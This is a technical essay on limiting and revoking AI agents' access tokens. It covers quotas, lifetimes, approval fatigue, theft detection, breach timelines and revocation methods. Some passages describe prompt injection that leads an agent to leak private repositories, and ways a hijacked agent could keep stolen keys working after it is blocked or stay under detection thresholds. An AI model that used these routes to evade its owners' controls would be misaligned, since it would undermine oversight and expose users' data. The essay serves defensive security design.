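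Laws and colleagues also built a Provider that keeps working correctly when an attacker controls one of its machines. Several machines must agree on each decision, which raised the overhead to 2.45 seconds, more than a quarter of the time the meeting task took without SAGA. An owner who wants this protection has a reason to choose larger quotas.

Agents that don't consult a language model before every request would notice the delay much more. If each request takes s milliseconds and each renewal takes 157, an agent spends this fraction of its time waiting for tokens:

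157 / (157 + Q × s).

With a quota of ten, an agent that takes three seconds per request spends 0.5% of its time waiting. A program that copies records at 10 ms per request spends 61%. To bring that down to 5%, the program would need a quota of about 300, but a thief who stole a new token could also make about 300 requests.

Parakhin gives a more favourable estimate, that the overhead is the renewal time divided by the quota. With a renewal time of one tick, this is 2% for a quota of 50 and 10% for a quota of ten. But these percentages measure how many requests lead to a renewal, not how long the agent waits. In the sales-record simulation, the agent makes 100 requests per tick, so it would use up a quota of 50 in half a tick and then wait one tick for the next credential, which means it would be waiting two-thirds of the time.

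An agent can avoid some of the waiting by fetching its next token before using up the current one. It then holds two valid tokens, and an attacker who hijacks the agent gets both.

### The load on the issuer

Tight limits also mean more work for the issuer. A token lasts until its lifetime L ends or until the agent has used its quota, which takes Q/v at v requests per minute. If the issuer can supply T tokens per minute, it can therefore serve about

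T × min(L, Q/v)

agents at a time, if each talks to one other agent.

In their NDSS slides, Syros and colleagues chart how many agents SAGA can serve with token lifetimes from one minute to 24 hours. They split the Provider's database into up to seven partitions, each copied to five machines. With seven partitions and 24-hour tokens, they put the capacity at about 270 million agents.

The slides call this figure measured, but it was almost certainly calculated from the Provider's speed, which they give as roughly 100,000 to 200,000 key operations a minute. If 270 million agents each renew once a day, the Provider has to answer 187,500 requests a minute, which is within that range. At that rate, it could support 11.25 million agents with hourly tokens, or 187,500 with one-minute tokens.

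The 270 million figure also appears to leave out the quota. If each agent made 100 requests a day with a quota of ten requests per token, it would need ten tokens a day instead of one, and the capacity would fall to 27 million agents. If every agent made a request every three seconds, each token would last 30 seconds and the Provider could serve about 94,000 agents. Agents that deal with several others need tokens for each, which reduces the number further. SAGA could still serve a large company with short-lived tokens, but the 270 million figure applies only to agents that rarely talk to each other.

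Laws and colleagues hardened SAGA's Provider against compromised machines, but it then handled about 1% as many of the most common requests as the ordinary version. If that ratio held in the larger system, it could support about 112,500 agents with hourly tokens, instead of 11.25 million. Two other defences that detect a dishonest Provider's actions, but don't prevent them, kept about 95% and 85% of the original speed.

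The receiving agent's owner also has extra work. A batch of 100 one-time keys lasts 100 days if other agents use one a day, but only 50 minutes if they use one every 30 seconds. At that rate, Alice would need software to upload new keys automatically, up to the allowance she has approved.

Renewals can also arrive in bursts. If 10,000 agents start work at nine o'clock with one-hour tokens, they will all need new ones at ten. The issuer can spread the load by giving each token a slightly different lifetime, for example between 54 and 60 minutes.

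### Tasks that stop halfway

Average delays are a poor guide to how often tasks fail. Suppose an agent works for 12 hours with five-minute tokens. It renews 143 times at 157 ms each, which takes 22 seconds in total, or 0.05% of the run. But if one renewal in 1,000 fails and the agent has no way to recover, the run has a 13% chance of failing (1 − 0.999¹⁴³). With one-hour tokens, the agent renews only 11 times and the chance falls to 1.1%.

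Agent runs lasting days are now realistic. Scalekit, which sells software for managing agents' credentials, points out that Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5 to work for that long. But a 20-minute demonstration may finish before its first token expires, so a developer can release an agent without testing token renewal.

The developer often can't choose a longer lifetime, because the service sets it. According to Scalekit, access tokens last 30 minutes at HubSpot, an hour at Google Workspace, and between 15 minutes and two hours at Salesforce, depending on the customer's settings. An agent that works with HubSpot for 12 hours has to renew its token 24 times, by Scalekit's count.

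When a token has expired, the service normally returns an error, and the agent can renew the token and repeat the request. Ordinary code should handle the renewal and retry, because a language model may not repeat the request exactly. Copies of an agent shouldn't share a refresh token, because if the issuer replaces refresh tokens at every use, the first copy to renew leaves the others with one that no longer works.

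Stopping between two steps can do more harm than not starting. For example, an agent might book a flight and then run out of requests before it can book the hotel. To avoid this, it can check before the first step that its token has enough time and requests left for both, and renew the token if not. It can't renew if its renewal budget is empty, so before starting the task it should also check that the budget covers the whole task.

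An outage at the issuer affects many agents at once. SAGA's agents can keep communicating while the Provider is down, but only until their tokens expire or reach their quotas. If tokens last five minutes, a 30-minute outage will stop all communication between agents within the first five. If tokens last 24 hours and agents got them at evenly spread times, only about 2% will expire during the outage, though more may reach their quotas.

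The NDSS slides propose keeping three copies of the Provider to survive one failure, or five to survive two. A receiving agent could also accept expired tokens during an outage, but then an attacker with a stolen token could keep using it past its expiry date by cutting the agent off from the Provider.

### Approval fatigue

An agent can renew a token automatically in a fraction of a second. Asking a person to approve the renewal takes much longer, and the person's answer becomes less useful the more often the agent asks.

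Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users avoided the prompts by isolating the agent from anything it could damage, which takes effort to set up. Users could also turn off every prompt with a single setting, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

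In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier checks commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier is better than its customers at blocking commands, but the testers' decline over a session doesn't depend on that comparison.

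These prompts were about commands rather than new tokens, but an owner who has to refill a renewal budget faces much the same decision. The budget protects Alice only if she might refuse a refill. If she refuses 5% of malicious requests, an attacker will usually get the refill on the first attempt.

Cutting the quota can cause this problem indirectly. Suppose Bob's agent makes 30 requests a day to Alice's agent and has an allowance of 15 one-time keys. With a quota of ten requests per key, the allowance covers 150 requests, so Alice has to approve a refill every five days. If she cuts the quota to one without changing the allowance, she has to approve two refills a day. She could keep the total at 150 requests by raising the allowance to 150 keys, but then the smaller quota would no longer reduce what an attacker can do before anyone notices.

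People who tire of approvals often grant broad permission instead. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. If the user signs in with an older type of GitHub token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every project the user can reach. In a reported attack, instructions planted in a public project made an agent read its user's private projects and publish their contents.

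A token that could only read the public project would have prevented this. But the user's next task might require write permission to repair some code, and the one after that might involve another project. Each new task would require another approval, which helps explain why users choose the broad token.

Fewer and more informative approval requests seem to work better. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections were probably ordinary disagreements about how to do the work, but they show that people read the plans. Alice might therefore make better decisions if she approved a whole task, with its purpose and the number of requests it needs, than if she approved each small refill. Where possible, the system should show her facts from its own records, because a hijacked agent could invent a plausible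 reason.

### Limits graded by sensitivity

One way to reduce approvals is to reserve the tightest limits for requests that can do the most damage. In their October 2026 proposal, Parkinson and colleagues give each kind of permission a weight w and let an agent hold it for at most L/w. With L set to 60 minutes, an agent can hold a read permission (weight 1) for 60 minutes and a write permission (weight 3) for 20. Administrative permissions, such as changing who has access, have a weight of 9, so the limit would be 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

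The agent also uses up a budget when it holds extra permissions. The budget refills over time, and the agent uses less of it by returning permissions early. In one example, an agent repairing a failed software build reads the code for six minutes, then gets write permission and makes the repair in another six. It then returns both the read and write permissions, having used 93 units. Requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240 units.

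In a second example, a malicious message makes an agent request access to one private project after another. Each request uses more of the agent's quota than the last, and too little is left for the ninth. The system then combines that request and the next 21 into a single question for the owner. This is much easier to judge than 22 separate prompts, because the owner can see that an agent whose task was to summarise some issues is asking for 22 private projects.

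Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it with real agents. They note that limiting how long an agent holds a permission doesn't limit the harm, since a thief can copy confidential data in seconds. Their weights measure what an agent can change, so reading a public web page and reading a medical record have the same weight. The proposal handles confidential data separately, by counting access to it more heavily against the agent's limit and by forbidding some combinations of permissions. A company that copied only the 60-minute and 20-minute lifetimes would give data thieves the longest access.

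Existing services may not offer lifetimes this precise. The tokens that GitHub issues to installed apps expire after one hour, so a 20-minute limit would require cancelling them early or passing each request through a separate program that checks the time.

*Token Management for AI Agents*, a guide for developers, sets limits differently, recommending token lifetimes of five minutes for agents that make few calls, 15 minutes by default, and 30 to 60 minutes for bound tokens. Binding a token to a key doesn't stop a hijacked agent or a thief who has also stolen the key, so the longer lifetimes suit a public catalogue better than a payment system. Fast revocation can also justify a longer lifetime.

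Parakhin would vary the type of limit as well as its size, using immediate revocation for financial operations and quotas for agents that make requests quickly. Parakhin also assigns expiry dates to bulk updates of sales records, which is odd because expiry performed worst in the simulation of that kind of work.

### Choosing the quota and the lifetime

An owner can work out both limits from how honest agents use the service, how much delay those agents can tolerate, and how much loss the owner can tolerate. Suppose Alice's agent also books meeting rooms for her company, and Bob's agent uses it to arrange training courses. The round trip to the Provider takes 150 ms.

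1. **Measure honest use.** Alice records requests for a few weeks before setting tight limits. She finds that 95% of tasks by Bob's agent need no more than 100 requests and take no more than 20 minutes.

2. **Find the smallest quota that keeps the delay tolerable.** Alice and Bob accept an average delay of 25 ms per request. Dividing 157 by 25 gives 6.28, so the quota must be at least 7. A task of 100 requests then needs 15 tokens, which take 2.4 seconds in total, or 23.6 ms per request.

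3. **Find the largest quota that keeps the loss tolerable.** A malicious booking costs up to $20 to undo. After Alice blocks Bob's agent, an attacker could still use up its current token, and she is willing to lose $200 this way. The quota can therefore be at most 10. Alice chooses 7. If the smallest acceptable quota had been larger than the largest, she would have had to accept more delay or more loss, or use a Provider closer to Bob's agent.

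4. **Set the lifetime.** An honest agent should usually reach its quota before its token expires. At 100 requests in 20 minutes, seven requests take 84 seconds on average, but agents sometimes pause to plan. Alice's records show that seven requests in a row almost always take less than four minutes, so she sets the lifetime to five.

5. **Count the tokens that a slow task might need.** In a task of 100 requests, Bob's agent can use up the quota of at most 14 tokens. In 20 minutes, at most four can expire. Adding one for the end of the task gives no more than 19 tokens. In that worst case the delay is 30 ms per request, slightly above the target. If 10,000 such agents worked at once, they would need at most 9,500 tokens a minute, well within the speed that Syros and colleagues report for the Provider.

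6. **Set the renewal budget and check the total loss.** With 19 one-time keys, a hijacked agent could make 133 requests before Alice had to approve more. If every request were a malicious booking, the loss would be $2,660, which is below the $3,000 that Alice is willing to risk before anybody notices. The lifetime doesn't lower this figure, because a fast attacker reaches each quota first.

7. **Check how often a person has to approve a refill.** If Bob's agent arranges one course every working day, Alice has to approve a refill every working day, and she will probably stop reading the requests. A week's allowance would be 95 keys, or 665 requests, which puts $13,300 at risk.

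The last two steps conflict because the calculation treats every request as a booking. Suppose 90 of the 100 requests in a typical task only check whether a room is free. Alice can then let Bob's agent have 95 keys a week but limit it to 50 bookings. This reduces the possible loss from bookings to $1,000, and she has to approve only one refill a week. A SAGA token doesn't distinguish between kinds of request, so her agent would have to count the bookings separately, across all the tokens it issues to Bob's agent. The availability checks still reveal when her company uses its rooms, so she should also keep the quota of seven on each token.

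Before enforcing the limits, Alice can run them for a week without refusing anything and count the honest tasks they would have stopped. About 5% of tasks exceeded her starting figures, so some tasks will need more keys. She should repeat the measurements when Bob changes the model behind his agent, because a faster model may use up a quota in seconds, and one that plans for longer may let its tokens expire.

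## Noticing that a token has been stolen

A service can't block a thief until somebody has noticed the theft. The exposure window is therefore the time it takes to detect the theft, plus the time to decide what to block, plus the time for the block to take effect. If detection takes five days, the decision takes three hours and the block takes ten minutes to reach every service, the window is just over 123 hours. Making the block instant would shorten the window by about 0.1%, whereas halving the detection time would shorten it by almost half.

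At Railway, detection took six and a half hours of the ten-hour window. At LiteLLM, staff noticed the published key but never revoked it, so noticing it did not protect the project.

### Counts that don't match

A thief's requests count against the same quota as the token holder's, so the holder runs out early. Suppose Bob's agent has a token with a quota of ten, and a thief who has stolen the agent's keys uses the same token for six requests. Alice's agent then refuses the fifth request from Bob's agent. If Bob's agent keeps its own count, that count will show only four accepted requests, so somebody else may have made the other six.

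This warning comes late, and a careful thief can avoid it. If Bob's agent normally uses only seven of its ten requests before its token expires, the thief can use the other three unnoticed. Alice's agent could make this detectable by including the number of requests left in every reply. Bob's agent could then detect even a single request by the thief the next time it made one itself. Alice's agent would also have to recognise retries, or a request that Bob's agent sent twice would look like theft.

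A thief with stolen keys can also get a separate token, which has its own count. But in SAGA, getting that token uses up one of the one-time keys that the Provider allows Bob's agent. If Bob's agent has taken five of its 15 keys but the Provider has recorded eight as taken, somebody else has probably taken the other three. Neither comparison detects a hijacked agent if the agent's own software records everything the attacker makes it do.

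### Refresh tokens used twice

OAuth issuers can detect some thefts by replacing the refresh token at every use, which is called rotation. If an issuer receives the same refresh token twice, two parties may have a copy. For example:

1. At 12:00, an agent receives an access token that lasts 15 minutes and a refresh token, R1.
2. At 12:05, a thief copies R1 from the agent's disk.
3. At 12:06, the thief sends R1 to the issuer and gets a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. The issuer records that R1 is used.
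4. At 12:15, the agent's access token expires, so the agent sends R1 to the issuer.
5. The issuer recognises R1 as a used token, refuses the exchange and revokes R2.

The issuer can't tell whether the agent or the thief made the exchange at 12:06, so it cuts off both, and the user has to approve the agent again. The same happens if the agent exchanges R1 first and the thief tries to exchange it later.

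In this example, the issuer detects the theft nine minutes after the thief first uses R1. The thief's access token may still work until 12:21 at services that check tokens offline. If the agent had been switched off for the weekend, the thief could have kept getting new tokens until Monday. Reuse detection also misses a thief who copies only access tokens, or takes the refresh token of an agent that its owner has stopped using but never disconnected.

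Lost replies cause false alarms. Suppose the agent sends refresh token R1 and the issuer replies with R2, but the reply never arrives. The agent still has only R1, so it sends R1 again, and the issuer receives a used token. The issuer also receives used tokens when two copies of an agent share a refresh token, or when somebody restores a computer from an old backup.

Even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If 10,000 agents each renew every 15 minutes, the issuer handles 960,000 exchanges a day. If one reply in 100,000 goes missing, the missing replies cause almost ten false alarms a day, or 288 a month. With one real theft a month, the issuer would cut off 288 legitimate agents for each stolen token.

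To avoid this, an issuer can accept a used refresh token again for a short grace period, such as 30 seconds. The issuer won't detect a thief who presents R1 during that period, but it can limit the damage by answering both requests with the same R2. If the second request came from a thief, the agent and the thief will both hold R2, and the issuer will probably detect the theft at the next renewal.

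### Refused requests

Honest agents sometimes present expired tokens, for example because their clocks are slow, and then renew them. A thief who can't renew a token may keep trying it or try other old ones. A refused request is therefore better evidence of theft if the token expired several days ago, or if the request came from an address the agent has never used, than if the token expired a few seconds ago.

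In October 2026, the security company Huntress reported thefts of Microsoft 365 sign-in tokens. The attackers replayed the stolen tokens successfully 497 times, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026). Huntress traced more than 200,000 failed attempts to the same block of internet addresses, over 400 for every success. In *Spike in invalid token usage (50173)*, Newton suggests searching Microsoft's logs for this pattern, a burst of invalid tokens within a short time.

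A stronger sign of theft is a bound token presented under the wrong identity, as in attack A5 on SAGA. Alice's agent refuses the request, but honest software has almost no reason to send one like it, so the attempt suggests that the token has leaked, either from Bob's agent or from the copy that Alice's agent keeps. Bob can't see the refusal, so Alice's agent has to report it to him. He can then check whether the thief also has his agent's keys.

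### Unusual places, rates and targets

A service can also compare each request with the agent's past behaviour. Newton, in *hunt-2025-034*, gives a log entry in which one address obtained a token and another used it to read a user's recent files. This change of address is a realistic clue. The software making the request also identified itself as "data_exfil_tool", but real thieves seldom use such obvious names, and the application's name suggests that the entry came from a test.

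Address checks suit agents that run on a company's servers and always connect from the same few addresses. They are less useful for an agent on a laptop that travels with its owner. Blocking the addresses a thief has already used helps only briefly. The Microsoft 365 attackers moved between six addresses. Markovic (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* that, in Huntress's view, blocking any one of them would have stopped at most one phase of the campaign.

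Request rates are easy to measure, but a patient thief can keep them low. The thief that Read and McCarthy followed kept its rate low for four days. The later surge was much easier to notice, but by then the thief was already running up charges.

Even when a thief makes few requests, what they request can reveal the theft. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, describes an intruder who used a chat agent's credential to list every type of record in the company's Salesforce customer database and then count the accounts, contacts and users. A chat agent that passes on messages from website visitors would rarely need to do either.

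A hijacked agent that uses its own token is hardest to spot. It connects from its usual address, signs with its own keys and can send requests at its usual rate. Only the content of its requests changes, and an uncompromised language-model agent's requests also vary from task to task. If an attacker makes Bob's agent ask about Alice's free afternoons, the questions look the same as those it would ask to schedule a real meeting.

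Comparing the requests with the agent's current task is more promising. An agent that is supposed to summarise one project's issues shouldn't request 22 private projects, but the agent in Parkinson and colleagues' example did. The service needs a description of the task to make this comparison, and a SAGA token doesn't include one.

### Detection in Parakhin's simulation

The automatic detector in Parakhin's third scenario gives each agent a trust score and revokes its permission when the score falls below 0.4. Five agents each have a 70% chance of making a request in each tick. At tick 50, an agent starts making 12 requests per tick. The table gives the average number of requests it made after the revocation. The last column adds the requests it made in the burst before the revocation, which Parakhin's totals leave out.

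| How access ends | After revocation | Since the burst began |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires after 3,000 ticks | 2,951 | about 3,000 |
| The issuer revokes the token immediately, and the message takes 10 ticks | 108 | about 160 |
| The token has a quota of 100 | 16 | about 65 |
| The agent checks with the issuer every 10 ticks | 11 | about 60 |

The last column is calculated from Parakhin's other figures. Under the expiry rule, the agent kept using its revoked permission for 245.9 ticks, until the simulation ended at tick 300. The detector must therefore have revoked it at about tick 54, four ticks after the burst began. By then the agent had made about 49 of the faster requests. With the quota or the periodic checks, most of the burst came before the detector acted.

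The number of requests left under the quota, 16, also depends on timing. The agent had used about 35 of its 100 requests by tick 50 and another 49 by the revocation. If it had renewed its token just before the revocation, it could have made almost 100 more.

Periodic checks did better than immediate revocation because the agent happened to check about two ticks after the revocation, while the revocation message took ten to arrive. Parakhin started the burst at tick 50 in every run, so the same timing recurred. If the revocation came at a random moment between checks, the agent would wait five ticks on average and make about 60 requests, even with no network delay.

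The change was also easy to detect, since the agent's request rate rose about 17-fold. Parakhin left the effect of the trust threshold on the results to later work. A lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms but give a thief more time, and a thief who only doubled the agent's usual rate might never reach it.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to each customer's other services. According to Salesloft's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens.

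Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

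The attacker had also stolen tokens for a separate email connection and used them on 9 August. Google's investigators confirmed this only on 28 August, and Google then revoked those tokens. The email tokens therefore worked for up to 19 days after their first known use, including the eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working.

Cloudflare published an exact timeline of what happened in its own Salesforce account:

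- **12 August, 22:14 UTC:** The attacker logs in with the stolen credential and lists the types of record.
- **14 August:** The attacker looks up how many requests Salesforce allows, which Cloudflare believes was a way to avoid detection.
- **17 August, 11:11:56:** The attacker starts a bulk job that copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds, then deletes the job to hide it.
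- **20 August:** Salesloft revokes the connection.
- **23 August:** Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare about the theft.

The revocation came three days too late to protect this data. A request quota would probably not have helped, because one bulk job can copy a whole set of records. A cap on the number of records or an alert on the first attempt to list every record type might have helped.

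The late warning also left other credentials exposed. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for support. It began its full investigation on 25 August, so the thief had at least eight days to use those tokens before Cloudflare replaced them. Cloudflare found no suspicious activity involving them.

### Klue, June 2026

Klue sells information about companies' competitors and connects to its customers' sales databases. According to Huntress's account in ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026), an attacker got into Klue's systems on 11 June with an old test credential that still worked. The attacker then added code that collected customers' OAuth tokens.

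*Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue noticed the activity on 12 June. On 16 June, employees at Huntress, a Klue customer, started getting emails in which the apparent attacker said they had downloaded the company's data. On 17 June, Salesforce disabled its connection to Klue, and OneTrust, another Klue customer, identified the activity in its Salesforce account (OneTrust, 2026). Klue made its first public statement on 19 June.

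Detection took about a day, much less than at Salesloft, but up to five more days passed before Salesforce cut the connection. The attacker may have lost access earlier, because Klue also revoked the stolen tokens, but Millward doesn't say when.

Klue had many tokens to revoke. *Cybersecurity Alert*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, names nine services whose tokens the attacker stole, including Slack, Zoom and Google Drive. Expert Insights' *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data* adds that the attacker used the stolen credentials to generate new Salesforce tokens. A short access-token lifetime alone would therefore not have ended the attacker's access.

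### Microsoft 365, July to September 2026

The Microsoft 365 campaign targeted people's accounts, but an agent that reads its owner's email relies on similar tokens. Most victims landed on a fake sign-in page that passed everything on to Microsoft's real one, including the second login check, such as a code from a phone. After a successful sign-in, the fake page kept the token Microsoft issued. *Widespread Token-Spraying Attacks Target Microsoft 365 Accounts* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Huntress followed the campaign from 14 July to 22 September and published its findings on 22 October.

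The attackers used the tokens almost at once. In two cases Markovic describes, the stolen session appeared at the attackers' address four and 12 minutes after the victim reached the second login check. In the slower case, the attackers added their own authenticator app to the account within another 51 minutes. At 19 organisations, they replaced the victim's login checks within three hours of first signing in.

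These changes can outlast the stolen token. The attackers also registered at least 48 fake computers, which can request new tokens until somebody deletes them. Even if the first token expired after an hour, the attackers could still get back in unless the victim's company noticed the extra app or computer.

The attackers hid the warning signs by adding rules that deleted incoming mail or moved it to rarely opened folders. The Hacker News reports that in one case, Microsoft's automatic protection rated an account as high risk only after the account had sent spam to hundreds of people.

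### Detection times and token lifetimes

The table sets these cases beside several from autumn 2026.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Copying Cloudflare's support cases | 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| Using a stolen Microsoft 365 session after the second login check | 4 and 12 minutes |
| From a GitHub search to the first data leaving a key vault | 5 minutes |
| Adding an authenticator app to a hijacked account | under 51 minutes |
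| First alert reaching an engineer at Railway | 6.5 hours |
| Klue noticing its intruder | about 1 day |
| WorkOS noticing its intruder | 5 days |
| Revoking Drift's Salesforce tokens after their first known use | 12 days |

These are incidents that companies chose or had to disclose, so they don't give a reliable average. But the attackers needed minutes, while the companies needed hours or days. Access tokens commonly last between five minutes and an hour, and the 12 days in the Drift case would cover 288 one-hour tokens in a row.

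If a thief has copied only a one-hour access token, it will usually expire before anybody notices the theft, so a blocklist adds little. A thief who can also renew the token keeps access until somebody detects it. Microsoft describes a group called Storm-2755 that kept its access by replaying stolen session tokens on a schedule until somebody revoked the sessions.

Short lifetimes also encourage attackers to automate. Microsoft lets people sign in on some devices by typing a short code into its website, and the code normally expires after 15 minutes. Sethumadhavan's *Evil Token* describes a phishing kit that criminals can rent, which generates these codes on demand so that the code has not expired when the victim enters it.

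Automated attackers can be easier to notice, though. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes attackers who used ARTEX, the framework behind the GitHub searches, to run more than 270 commands in an hour. The tool left odd text strings and internal identifiers that defenders can search for. An automatic detector could react to such traces within seconds, but a person reading the alert may need longer than the three and a half minutes it took to copy Cloudflare's data.

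## Blocklisting the thief and revoking the token

An owner who has noticed a theft needs to stop the thief from getting new tokens and from using the ones already issued. A blocklist lets the issuer refuse the thief new tokens. Cancelling live tokens is harder, because the cancellation has to reach every service that accepts them.

### Blocking an agent in SAGA

To block Bob's agent, Alice adds a rule to her contact policy that sets the agent's allowance to −1. The Provider then refuses to give the agent one-time keys. An allowance of zero would have the same effect, but −1 distinguishes a forbidden agent from one that has used up its keys. The Provider also uses −1 for agents that no rule admits.

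The most specific rule applies, so Alice can block one agent and still admit the rest of its company. For the same reason, if she blocks a whole company by setting it to −1 but an older rule gives its calendar agent 15 keys, the calendar agent keeps its keys until she removes that rule. She can't shut down Bob's agent altogether, because SAGA lets only an agent's owner deactivate it.

Syros and colleagues give two accounts of whether blocking an agent ends its live token. In their security analysis, an attacker can use another agent's token only until it expires, it reaches its quota, or the victim removes that agent from the contact list. In their description of attack A8, blocking the agent only prevents it from getting new one-time keys.

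The protocol's steps support the second account. The Provider stores Alice's policy, but requests don't pass through the Provider. Her agent checks whether the token belongs to the agent presenting it, whether it has expired and whether it has requests left. Changing the policy affects none of these checks, so the live token keeps working.

Alice's agent can revoke the tokens it issued to Bob's agent by deleting its stored copies. The next request that uses one of those tokens then fails because the token matches nothing on record. SAGA software could delete the copies automatically whenever Alice blocks an agent. Owners can check whether theirs does by blocking a test agent that holds a valid token and seeing whether its next request succeeds.

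Deleting tokens doesn't cancel one-time keys that Bob's agent has fetched but not yet exchanged. These keys have no expiry date, and Alice's agent doesn't check the Provider's current policy before issuing a token. A hijacked agent could therefore save its keys and exchange them after the block, even months later. To prevent this, Alice's agent needs its own blocklist, which it checks before issuing a token as well as before answering a request.

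An attacker who owns another registered agent could get around that list too, because Alice's signature on a one-time key names her agent but not the agent that may use the key. Laws and colleagues point out that an attacker who obtains a key can use it later under a different identity. Alice's surest remedy is to discard all her unused keys and upload a new batch, although honest agents that have just fetched a key will then have to fetch another.

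### From the theft to the last accepted request

Suppose each token has a quota of ten requests and a lifetime of one hour. An attacker hijacks Bob's agent and makes one request every five minutes to avoid attention.

| Time | Event | Attacker's requests so far |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The attacker takes over. The current token has six requests left. | 0 |
| 09:30 | The attacker uses the last of the six and gets a new token, valid until 10:30. | 6 |
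| 09:45 | Alice notices odd questions. | 9 |
| 09:52 | Alice sets the allowance to −1. The new token has six requests left. | 10 |
| 10:20 | Alice's agent accepts the attacker's last request. | 16 |
| 10:25 | Alice's agent refuses the next request, and the Provider refuses a new key. | 16 |

The exposure window is 80 minutes, including 28 minutes after the block. If Alice's agent had deleted the token at 09:52, the last accepted request would have been at 09:50, and the attacker would have made 10 requests instead of 16.

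In general, suppose the attacker holds several live tokens when Alice blocks the agent. Token i has used kᵢ of its Qᵢ requests and expires after a further time rᵢ. The attacker also has h unexchanged keys and makes v requests per unit of time. If Alice's agent deletes nothing, the attacker can make at most

Σ min(Qᵢ − kᵢ, v × rᵢ) + h × min(Q, v × L)

more requests. In the example there is one live token with six requests left, and h is zero. If the attacker had saved five keys, the limit would be 6 + 5 × 10 = 56 requests, and there would be no fixed time by which the attacker had to make them.

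### Three ways to cancel a live token

Alice's agent can cancel a token immediately because it both issued the token and checks it. In OAuth, the issuer and the service are often separate. OAuth's revocation standard lets an application ask the issuer to cancel a token, but this doesn't notify services that check tokens offline. Liu, Yu and Zhang note in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) that, according to the standard, a cancellation may reach some servers later than others.

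One solution is for the service to check the token with the issuer at each use. OAuth's introspection standard defines this exchange, in which the service sends the token and the issuer returns whether it is active. A revoked token then fails at its next use, but every request has to wait for the issuer's response. Subramanian and Sengupta think this delay is acceptable in most cases. A service can reduce the delay by caching each response for, say, 30 seconds, but then a revoked token may work for up to another 30 seconds.

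The issuer can instead publish a status list, a file with one bit for each token. The token contains its position in the list, and the service checks whether the bit there is 0 (valid) or 1 (revoked). A list for a million tokens takes only 125 kilobytes before compression. The service downloads the list and uses its copy for a fixed time, during which it can't detect new revocations. If the list passes through two caches that each keep it for five minutes, the delay can reach ten minutes. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents, therefore recommends that each check record where the status came from, when somebody last observed it and how fresh it is.

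In the third method, the issuer notifies services of revocations. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines signed messages for this, which the issuer can push to services or services can collect. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the result as near-real-time revocation. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the component that keeps an agent's private keys in secure hardware also subscribes to these messages. It destroys the keys when the company's login system revokes the agent, so a hijacked agent can't sign requests even to services that missed the message.

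The table compares the methods for an issuer with 1,000 services that each receive 100 requests per second. It assumes ten revocations a day.

| Method | Delay | Load on the issuer | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at each use | Until the next request | 100,000 checks per second | The service must refuse every request or accept tokens unchecked |
| Status list, cached for five minutes | Up to five minutes | About three downloads per second | The service can use its copy until it is out of date, then faces the same choice |
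| Pushed messages | Usually seconds | 10,000 messages per day | Revocations don't arrive, and revoked tokens work until they expire |

Pushed messages use the fewest resources of the methods here, but they fail silently. If a service receives no messages, either the issuer hasn't revoked any tokens or the connection has broken, so the issuer should also send regular test messages.

Even when a revocation message travels fast, a stolen token can be used for some requests before it arrives. In Parakhin's banking simulation, revocation messages took ten ticks to arrive, and the three agents made an average of 14.9 unauthorised requests, about half as many as expiry or the quota allowed.

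### Messages that arrive but change nothing

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a revocation message arrives but doesn't reach the machines that enforce it. They set up eight gateways, which check an agent's permission before passing its requests to a file store or database. Two receivers each collected revocation messages for four gateways. They then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

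Both receivers confirmed that they had received and stored the message, so from the issuer's side the revocation had succeeded. But the four disconnected gateways kept accepting requests. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls went through and changed a file or a database record. When the researchers repeated the experiment on new machines, they got the same numbers. Once they restored the connection, all the gateways refused every call.

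The test disconnected half the gateways, so its failure rate of almost 50% doesn't show how often revocations fail in practice. It did show that the issuer couldn't tell from delivery confirmations whether a revocation had worked.

Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent on ten tasks, each repeated twice, and revoked its permission after its first call. When revocation worked, the agent tried 31 more calls across all the runs, and the gateways refused them all. When revocation failed, the agent made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed something. To know that a revocation has worked, an owner therefore needs confirmation from every gateway and evidence that nothing changed afterwards. Even this can't rule out a gateway the owner forgot to list.

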